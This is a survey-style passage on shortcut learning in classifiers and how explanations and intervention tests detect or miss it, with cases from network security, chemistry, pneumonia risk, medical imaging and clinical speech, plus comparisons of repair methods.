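One of the classifiers Jacobs and colleagues examined was a published neural network that detects traffic from a VPN, a service that sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection. The network reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its developers had reported almost perfect results. Jacobs's team rebuilt the network and extracted a decision tree with only three checks, each on a single byte. The tree agreed with the network on every test case.

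The three bytes had different meanings in the two kinds of recording:

| Byte | Most VPN recordings | Other recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Part of the packet length | Part of the receiving machine's address |
| 47 | Part of the position of a fragment in a split packet | Part of the sending machine's address |
| 49 | Code for the transport protocol | Part of the sending machine's address |

The tree first tests whether byte 49 is at most 17. It is in most VPN recordings, where the byte holds a protocol code and the only codes in the data were 6 and 17. In the other recordings, the byte comes from a hardware address. A random byte is greater than 17 about 93% of the time, so this test separates nearly all the sessions. Two machines had smaller values, and the tree uses byte 43 to separate them from the VPN sessions. It uses byte 47 to identify a few VPN sessions where byte 49 is above 17.

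The ordinary and VPN recordings differed in a way unrelated to VPNs. The ordinary recordings began with an extra header containing the machines' addresses, which shifted every later byte to a different position. Roughly 90% of the VPN recordings lacked this header.

Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN sessions to imitate ordinary traffic. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified all of these sessions. They also altered longer stretches of bytes:

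| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes made no difference. The tree had matched the network's outputs perfectly but was wrong about which bytes the network needed, which is the problem Rudin warned about with surrogates. The tree still helped by leading the researchers to the headers, and the longer edits confirmed that the network depended heavily on that part of the recording. But an examiner who trusted the tree completely would have corrected three bytes and left the shortcut in place.

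Another classifier was trained to recognise 13 kinds of attack, including Heartbleed, which tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. According to the decision tree used to explain it, the classifier recognised Heartbleed by the size of the server's largest packet. The researchers looked for other features that identified the attack and found that the attackers in the training data had never closed their connections between messages. They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with similar packet sizes, but closed each connection after the server's response. The classifier missed all 1,000, although the tree's rule would have caught them, so packet size alone can't have been enough for the classifier to recognise the attack.

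A third classifier, nPrintML, reads packets bit by bit and has 4,480 inputs. Its tree relied on a counter that limits how many network devices a packet can pass through. Operating systems start this counter at different values, and the people who created the data had run most attacks from one kind of machine and the denial-of-service attacks from another. The researchers removed the counter and retrained the classifier, then repeated this with the next most important inputs. The classifier still had an F1 of 0.990 when only the bits of a single optional field were left. On traffic from a university campus, the original classifier's average F1 was 0.282, and it detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts.

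Jacobs and colleagues could examine only models with public code and data, which they warn do not represent the whole field. All the examples are research models.

### Shortcuts found by looking at the data

The tree for another model, Kitsune, suggested that it detected one attack mainly by the volume of traffic. Arp, Quiring and colleagues had already plotted the traffic in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) and seen an obvious jump when the attack began. A simple threshold on the number of packets had an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.968 for Kitsune.

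Arp and colleagues also looked at the data first in most of their other examples. One was VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in program code. They read a random selection of its training examples and noticed that certain buffer sizes, the amounts of memory a program sets aside, appeared almost only in safe code. A size of 32 occurred 116 times, 115 of them in safe examples. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which gave high scores to the placeholders for numbers, many of which stood for buffer sizes. It also gave high scores to brackets and commas, and the researchers admit that the explanations were hard to interpret.

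They did not change the buffer sizes to see whether the answers changed. Their other evidence came from a much simpler classifier that looked only at short runs of symbols. It found 96.3% of the flaws, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker at the same rate of false alarms. This suggests that a classifier could do well on the data without any real understanding of programs. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) showed that a simple classifier could score highly on this kind of task from word counts alone.

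Arp and colleagues examined classifiers that identify a program's author. They compared files from a programming competition and found that contestants reused their own templates, including code that the program never used. Removing the unused code from the test files reduced accuracy by 48%. This is a strong intervention test, and devising it did not require an explanation method.

Explanation played a larger part in their study of Android malware. One of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless was the web address play.google.com. Most harmless apps in Android malware datasets come from Google's store, while many malicious ones come from Chinese app stores, so the classifier had partly learned where an app came from. When all the apps came from Google's store, the share of malware it detected fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. The researchers had already noticed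 the difference in sources, though, and they could inspect the classifier's weights directly because it was linear.

### Molecules with a known rule

Nobody may know the correct rule for which molecules bind to a real drug target, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier has learned the wrong one. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, avoided this problem by inventing the labels. They wrote 16 rules, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl", and used each one to label real molecules as binding or not, so the classifiers never learned from measurements of actual binding.

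The researchers trained two types of neural network on each rule. They used integrated gradients to score every atom, then calculated what they call an attribution AUC. For a rule that requires certain groups of atoms, this is the chance that a random atom from one of those groups scores higher than a random atom from the rest of the molecule. They averaged it over the test molecules. Results for one type of network included:

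| Rule for binding | AUC of the classifier | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |

A low attribution AUC could mean that the classifier had learned the wrong rule or that the attributions were wrong. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues edited molecules near the atoms with unexpected scores. One molecule satisfied the third rule in the table, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. After a small change that kept all three required groups, the probability fell to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule with a low attribution AUC. These failures prove that the networks had not learned the exact rules, but because the molecules were hand-picked, they do not show how often this would cause errors.

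They also tried a more realistic rule, based on a hypothesis about what makes molecules bind to the protein ADRB2. The rule required a benzene ring connected by a two-carbon chain to a charged nitrogen group. The classifier had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on held-out molecules, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, meaning atoms in the required pattern usually scored below the others. Only the nitrogen group consistently scored high. When the researchers altered a molecule to break the rule, the classifier still gave it a 0.995 probability of binding.

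Chemists can use this procedure to test a dataset before relying on it. They write down their hypothesis, relabel the molecules to fit, train a classifier and check whether it learns the hypothesis. If it doesn't, a classifier trained on the real measurements could easily go wrong too. However, the procedure doesn't directly examine the classifier they intend to use. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) found high AUCs and poor attribution scores with simpler models as well as neural networks.

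### Asthma and the risk of pneumonia

The best-known case in patient records began in the mid-1990s, when an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features.

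The project also tried a program that learns readable rules. One rule it learned was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Hospitals that used a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home.

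The rule learner exposed the pattern, not a post-hoc explanation. It was a separate model, trained on the patients' records rather than on the neural network's answers. The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the same thing. This was very plausible, but Caruana and colleagues report no test of it. Someone could have changed the asthma entry in a few records and checked whether the predicted risk fell.

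Such a test would not have settled the matter, though, because the researchers were more worried about patterns they hadn't thought of. They knew several ways to correct a neural network's treatment of asthma, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. So they rejected the neural networks before any were used on patients and chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

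Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a model of the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here y records whether the patient died, g converts the expected value of y into a risk score, and β₀ is a constant. Each f_j is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of features. A doctor can inspect each curve and redraw any that seem dangerous. The model had 56 of these terms and an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846).

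The asthma pattern appeared again, along with lower predicted risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier or more aggressive treatment. Caruana's later abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The team hadn't known this in the 1990s because the rule learner had found no such rules. The decision to reject the neural network looks even better in hindsight, but the rule learner, though readable, had missed part of the problem.

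Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is for. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict outcomes under normal care, and these patients do well under normal care. Testing the model on data from other hospitals might not reveal the danger, because those hospitals probably treat asthma patients aggressively too. The chest drains in pneumothorax X-rays cause the same difficulty.

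### The case for models that people can read

Rudin's claim that readable models often lose little or no accuracy comes partly from her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where she found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. Readability can therefore increase accuracy over the course of a project, even if a readable model is slightly less accurate on a single test.

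The pneumonia data support her, since the most accurate model in the later comparison was also readable. But the 1990s results show that this depends on which readable models are available. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, so the researchers gave up a good deal of accuracy when they chose logistic regression for safety.

Jacobs and colleagues consider readable models impractical for most network security problems, because the useful patterns lie in complicated raw data. A rule about byte 49 is easy to read but can't be interpreted until an expert finds out what the byte contains. Even with a readable model of patient records, someone has to notice that a curve is wrong. The asthma error was easy to spot because it contradicted basic medical knowledge, but a less surprising error among 56 curves might pass unnoticed.

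### Products in service

Public cases from hiring, lending, fraud detection and content moderation are scarce. The clearest comes from *Lost in Moderation* (2025), for which Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services that websites use to detect hate speech, including ones from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They found that the services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. As a result, the services flagged harmless posts about these groups and posts arguing against hatred, but missed hateful posts that used coded language.

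These services were in use, but researchers had already reported the cue in hate-speech models that anyone can download. Hartmann and colleagues wanted to know whether commercial products had the same fault. They recommend that providers give customers better guidance on choosing thresholds and say more about the services' limitations.

COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a more disputed case. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin thinks ProPublica made the mistake in her rearrest example, because COMPAS might use age and criminal history in a more complicated way than the simple model allowed for. If she is right, one of the most famous explanations of a deployed product attributed its scores partly to race, which the product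 didn't use.

In hiring, Fortune (2026) reported a study of racial disparities in algorithms from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants with online games and whose customers include major employers. A disparity in results is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify which game or trait caused it. Tilleke & Gibbins' *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023) repeats a story about a résumé screener that treated the name Jared and high school lacrosse as the best signs of a good employee. This would be a good example of a shortcut, but a law firm's second-hand account is weak evidence for how anyone found it or whether an employer was using the tool.

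There seems to be no public report of a post-hoc explanation being the first to reveal a shortcut in a deployed credit or fraud model. Companies have little reason to publish such discoveries, so interviews with their staff (discussed in "How often explanation changes a deployment decision") are a better source than published cases.

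## Confirming a suspected shortcut and removing it

The decision tree for the VPN classifier matched the network on every test case, but the three bytes the tree used turned out to have no effect on the network's output. A heat map can likewise highlight inputs that don't affect a classifier's output. At best it gives the examiner a suspicion, which an intervention test can confirm or dispel.

### The procedure

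1. Write down the cue, the class and the expected direction before editing anything. "A ruler in the photograph raises the score for leaf blight" is testable, but "the model looks at the background" is not.
2. Alter only the cue. Add it to inputs that lack it and remove it from inputs that have it. Adding is usually more convincing, as with the copyright tag that made a horse detector respond to a car.
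3. Make control edits of the same size, position and contrast that don't involve the cue. The random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped alongside the side markers served this purpose.
4. Measure how far the output moves and how many answers change.
5. Measure accuracy separately on inputs with and without the cue.

For step 4, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score. The examiner takes inputs that lack the cue and that the classifier f does not assign to class j, adds the cue to each, and counts the share that move to class j:

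spurious score = P( f(x with cue) = j, given f(x) ≠ j )

Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a cue they had planted, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. They chose these thresholds to get clear-cut models for an experiment, not to set a safety standard. A deployed classifier could score 0.3 and still make many mistakes because of the cue.

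A pasted cue may look artificial, so *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses real photographs that show the cue but not the object, 75 for each of 100 cues. It compares the class probabilities for these photographs with those for genuine pictures of the class. This measure is also called a "spurious score", but it is not comparable with the earlier one. The researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers misclassified, so the collection shows that such errors happen but cannot be used to estimate how often.

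The examiner also needs to know whether the cue has more effect than an arbitrary edit. She makes n control edits and counts the number r that have at least as large an effect as the cue. The permutation p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

If the cue were no different from the controls, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 edits, and p is the chance that it would rank this high. Using r/n instead would give a p of zero whenever no control matched the cue, and no finite number of controls can justify that. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) derives the formula for random permutations, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves it exact under certain conditions, including that the random draws all differ from one another and from the original.

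Tests on edited pictures are usually weakest in how well the control patches match the suspected cue. If most control patches come from an empty black border, almost any visible object will affect the classifier's output more than they do. The number of controls also limits how small the p-value can be. An examiner who tests 20 cues and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 20 must reach 0.0025 for each cue. This requires at least 399 controls per cue, because the smallest possible p-value with 399 controls is 1/400, or 0.0025.

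### An invented example

Suppose a phone app detects blight in photographs of leaves, and its heat maps of diseased leaves highlight a ruler that the photographers had laid beside the leaves.

The examiner takes 200 photographs that contain no ruler and that the classifier labels healthy, then pastes a ruler into each. The label changes to "blight" in 130 of them, so the spurious score is 130/200 = 0.65. Pasting in a plain strip of the same size and brightness instead changes only 12 labels, or 0.06.

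The ruler also raises the average blight score by 0.41. She repeats the edit with 199 other objects of similar size, and three of them raise the average by at least as much, so p = 4/200 = 0.02. If those three are a tape measure and two printed labels, the classifier probably responds to printed marks in general, and removing rulers would not be enough.

She then checks how many diseased leaves the classifier detects:

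| Diseased leaves | Number | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| With a ruler | 400 | 380 (95%) |
| The same leaves, ruler erased | 400 | 290 (72.5%) |
| The same leaves, a patch of background erased | 400 | 376 (94%) |
| Photographed without a ruler | 100 | 60 (60%) |

The difference between leaves with and without a ruler is 35 percentage points, but erasing the ruler accounts for only 22.5 of them. The leaves photographed without a ruler may also be harder to classify, perhaps because the disease is at an earlier stage. Chest drains in pneumothorax X-rays raised the same problem.

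### Removing the part that should matter

An examiner can run a partial-input test, such as giving a question-answering network an empty question, without first suspecting a particular cue. The examiner removes the relevant part of the input, then either trains a new model on the rest, which shows whether the data contain some other cue, or runs the existing model on the rest, which reveals more about that particular model.

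In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) confirmed a suspected shortcut and removed it, using 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest dataset. They blacked out the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle covering them, and made reverse images showing only the lungs. Models trained and tested on images with the rectangle blacked out had an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. Models that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored between 0.60 and 0.77, so those three variables probably don't explain the whole result.

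They also tested a model trained on complete images. In the 2024 preprint, Sourget and colleagues reported its AUCs for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Lungs blacked out along their outline | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, cut out along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because effusion collects around the lungs, so some of the fluid may lie outside the outline. The cut-out lungs also looked unlike anything in training. As a check, a radiology resident examined images without lungs that included 35 cases of the five conditions. He found only two, one of them an enlarged heart that was still in the picture, so the models were mostly using information that he could not.

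The researchers then made heat maps with SHAP, which hides different combinations of image parts and divides the change in output among those parts. For enlarged hearts, the maps highlighted pacemakers, an understandable shortcut because many patients with heart disease have one. When the lungs were missing, the maps highlighted the edges of the image, for no reason the researchers could see.

Partial-input tests miss shortcuts inside the relevant part of the input. Models for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, scored close to chance when the disc was hidden, as they should. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma pictures only, the AUC of a model trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. The model was apparently responding to size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. However, it might have been responding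 to the size of the visible area, since the disc itself was not enlarged. Sourget and colleagues conclude that their method measures only the risk of a shortcut.

### Dementia in the silence

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained a classifier on the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for this task, which contains recordings of people describing a picture. Its accuracy was 97.2%, compared with about 80% on similar datasets, which made them suspicious. They then ran a partial-input test, training on the silences alone, and accuracy was 98.9%.

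The researchers had joined the silences together and used only the first 35 seconds, which removed most of the information about pauses that might distinguish people with dementia. Silences from three other datasets gave scores between 56.7% and 61.3%. In another test, the researchers trained a classifier on the participants' speech and ran it on the interviewer's, and it still identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time. Background noise and other recording conditions are the likely cause.

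Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same problem in other clinical speech datasets. Their scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class according to its size:

| Dataset and condition | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, slurred speech | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WoZ, depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
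| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each test set held about a fifth of the speakers, which for TORGO was three people. In DAIC-WoZ, 76% of participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66. MDVR-KCL shows no sign of the problem with these features, though with another set of features and noise reduction, classifiers did as well on silence as on the full recordings. Jouaiti and Ma cite an earlier study that also found classifiers learning TORGO's recording conditions, which strengthens the case against that dataset.

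Explanation was of limited help with TORGO. It identified loudness as the most important feature, and loudness could easily depend on the microphone. The researchers therefore equalised the loudness, but as with the knee X-rays, correcting one cue was not enough. Silence alone still scored 0.92, and the explanation for full recordings now emphasised other features of the sound.

### Detecting a cue, using it and doing harm

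A model may be able to detect a cue without using it, and using it may do no harm. Jouaiti and Ma's fifth dataset, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so there was no diagnosis to predict. The researchers instead predicted where each recording was made, and silence alone gave an F1 of 0.89. This shows that the recording site is detectable, but not whether a stuttering classifier would use it.

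To show use, the examiner has to change the cue and watch the output of the model in question. To show harm, she also has to know how common the cue will be where the model runs. If a share s of diseased leaves have a ruler beside them, the leaf classifier should detect roughly

s × 95% + (1 − s) × 60%

In the held-out test, s was 0.8, which gives 88%. Farmers rarely photograph leaves with a ruler, so for them the figure would be about 60%. At a research station that puts a ruler in every picture, the classifier would detect most diseased leaves but also flag many healthy ones. If the station used rulers only for leaves that already looked diseased, the shortcut might even improve accuracy.

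### Repairing the data

The most direct fix is to stop the cue from predicting the label. Developers can collect images of diseased leaves without rulers and healthy leaves with them, or remove the cue from every input. Liu and colleagues reduced the background noise in the Pitt recordings and equalised their volume. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on silence and from 97.2% to 82% on full recordings. The same processing barely changed accuracy on full Mandarin recordings (81% before, 80.7% after), so it probably removed little real information about dementia.

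Replacing the model without changing the data is less promising. *Spurious Features Everywhere* reports that cues found with one classifier also misled others, and that every model trained only on the standard ImageNet data relied heavily on them.

### Repairing the model

Developers who can't get better data can try to correct the model. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of doing this:

- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group. A group is a combination of class and cue, such as diseased leaves without a ruler.
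- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction v in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue. It replaces each activity a with (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz, where z is the average activity for pictures without the cue, so all pictures look the same along v.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to changes along v.
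- **CFKD** generates counterexamples. It alters pictures until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If not, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.

The comparison did not include pruning, which removes the parts of a network that respond to a cue. P-ClArC is the closest of the five methods, but it removes variation along one direction of activity and leaves the network's units in place.

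The conditions were deliberately harsh. Most of the training sets had only 800 pictures, and in at least one class the cue agreed with the label 98% of the time. That left 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures in each of the smallest groups. The exception was a set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the size of a follicle is a natural shortcut for its stage of growth. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in percent, for six of the nine versions tested:

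| Task and cue | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer, hospital's colour tint | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer, tint linked to one class only | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
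| Follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine versions. However, the later study is not an independent replication of CFKD. Both researchers had also worked on Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, which promotes CFKD. CFKD's scores for the five tasks are also identical in the two papers.

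CFKD also relied on a teacher that many developers would lack, a second model trained on data without the shortcut. Anyone who has such data could train the classifier on it directly. Otherwise a person has to be the teacher, and four altered versions of each of 1,000 pictures would require 4,000 judgements. The method depends on these judgements. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher's answers with random ones, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The choice of image generator also matters. On the cancer images, one alternative generator brought no improvement and two made the classifier worse.

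The other four methods had a different advantage, because the table assumes that someone has labelled the cue in every picture. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from SpRAy, but failed for four of the nine versions. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8%, lower than the uncorrected model. P-ClArC's best results were less impressive, but it improved the average in every test with either kind of label.

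The comparison was probably unfair to DFR. Its developers recommend retraining on images the model hasn't seen, but here it had to reuse training images, usually only 32 of them. The model already classified almost all of these correctly, so it had little left to learn. With 372 follicle images, DFR came second.

Removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. On the squares, Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%. But its average over the four groups was 61.3%, so the two large groups can't have averaged more than about 72%. The original model classified nearly all the cases in those two groups correctly. A developer who checked only the usual held-out accuracy would think the repair had ruined the classifier. CFKD did much better on this task, with at least 88.3% accuracy in every group.

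Average accuracy can also hide a failed repair. For blond hair, DFR raised the average slightly, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. It was also hard to choose the best version of a repaired model, because a version could look good just by getting two validation pictures right. This particularly affected P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings to tune.

The study used one network design, two classes per task and one intended cue at a time, so the ranking may not hold for larger models. Bender and colleagues also tested CFKD on a classifier built on UNI, a large model already trained on tissue images. CFKD raised the average group accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%, compared with 73.6% for DFR. For a network trained from scratch on the same task, CFKD raised it from 55.3% to 78.7%.

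## Missed shortcuts and false alarms

Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on rulers can paste rulers into photographs and count how many answers change. This test only works for a cue someone already has in mind, and people turn to explanations largely to find cues they haven't thought of. Researchers have tested whether explanations can do this by planting a cue in a model's training data and checking whether the explanations expose it. They found that heat maps can miss a cue the model depends on and can also highlight one it ignores.

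### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a finished model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. To see whether explanations would help her, the researchers trained models to grade knee X-rays, estimate age group from hand X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a cue in the training pictures of a single class, either a small tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. Unlike the sound models, the flawed models depended heavily on the cue.

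For heat maps, they measured how similar two maps looked, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and two random images score close to 0. They made three comparisons:

- Known cue: the flawed model's map of a picture with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- Unknown cue: the flawed model's map of a picture without the cue, against the sound model's map of the same picture. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the engineer.
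- False alarm: the sound model's map of a picture with the cue, against the flawed model's map of that picture. A high value is bad, because the engineer might reject a sound model.

They tested four methods, including integrated gradients. Three of them gave similar results on hand X-rays. The fourth, guided backpropagation, blocks negative signals on the way back through the network and behaved differently:

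| Comparison | Tag, three methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps located the tag reasonably well but not the blur. They also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. For sound models, the maps' similarity to the ideal map of the tag ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, not far below the 0.65 to 0.81 for flawed models. For dog breeds, the sound models' range (0.73 to 0.81) fell within the flawed models' range (0.71 to 0.88).

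Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps would not reveal an unknown cue, but the numbers in the middle row are hard to interpret. By their own rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most methods produced different maps for the flawed and sound models. Some of that difference could be ordinary variation between training runs, but they don't report a comparison of two sound models, which would show how much. In any case, the engineer has no second model to compare with.

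A cue also counts as "unknown" here only if the engineer sees no pictures containing it. That is realistic for a hospital testing a purchased model on its own X-rays, which lack the developer's tag, but less so for the developer, whose held-out pictures would include it.

Concept scores caused fewer false alarms. They exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but they did not expose the blur. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the flawed and sound models had similar scores. A program that cuts pictures into segments and tests each one as a concept could remove the need to think of the tag first. However, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures the researchers tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

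Ranking training examples by influence worked if the engineer started from a picture with the cue, because the top-ranked examples then tended to contain it too. But she would have to know which picture to choose. The ranking could also give her false confidence in a flawed model. A common check is whether the most influential examples belong to the same class as the test picture, and the flawed models did better on this check than the sound ones.

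### Asking people whether to deploy a model

Adebayo and colleagues also showed a dog-breed classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
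|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw no explanation gave the flawed model a median rating of 4, with or without a warning. Among people who weren't warned, all three kinds of explanation lowered this to 3, the middle of the scale, but influential examples also lowered the sound model's rating to 3. Only people who had both concept scores and a warning rejected the flawed model, with a median rating of 2. Each concept score comes with the concept's name, which may have helped people connect the score to the warning.

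The wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues had a more encouraging result, but the cue there was snow, which is familiar and takes up a large part of a photograph. An examiner can't count on other cues being so obvious.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They tested whether explanations contain any trace of an unknown cue, even one people can't see, by using a second classifier, the detector, in place of the human examiner.

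For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models to classify pictures of simple shapes. The cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell if an explanation from one of the other 60 models came from a flawed one. In theory, the loss ℓ of an ideal detector, measured in bits, would be

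ℓ = 1 − D(flawed, sound)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It equals 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors fell short of the ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead, with 0.5 for guessing:

| Pictures | Cue | Heat maps | Influential examples | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
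| Flat shapes | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes | Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D shapes | Stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D shapes | Noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

For the 3D shapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate even on heat maps of pictures that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the affected class. A person looking at these maps would see no obvious sign of a problem.

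Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy task, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue comparison, against 1.000 for perfect maps, so a worthless explanation can get a high score. The problem probably depends on the kind of picture, because Adebayo and colleagues found that random images scored close to zero.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The detector needed explanations from 70 models with the same planted cue, which an examiner wouldn't have for an unsuspected cue. The detector would be much more useful if it could learn to recognise a new cue from a range of planted ones, but Cardozo and colleagues report no test of this.

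### A watermark that the model ignores

The clearest evidence about false alarms comes from Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the data. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In another, it appeared on half of each and was uninformative. The third version had no watermark. The networks' AUCs on each kind of test data were:

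| Watermark in training | Tested with informative mark | Tested with uninformative mark | Tested with no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Networks trained with a mark that predicted the class did much worse when it stopped predicting the class, so they, unlike the other networks, had learned to use the mark as a shortcut. If heat maps show what a network has learned, they should highlight the mark mainly for the networks that learned this shortcut.

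Clark and colleagues made heat maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each picture, they divided the average importance of the watermark area by the average importance of the whole picture. This ratio was around 2 for pictures with a watermark and around 1 for those without, whatever the network had learned.

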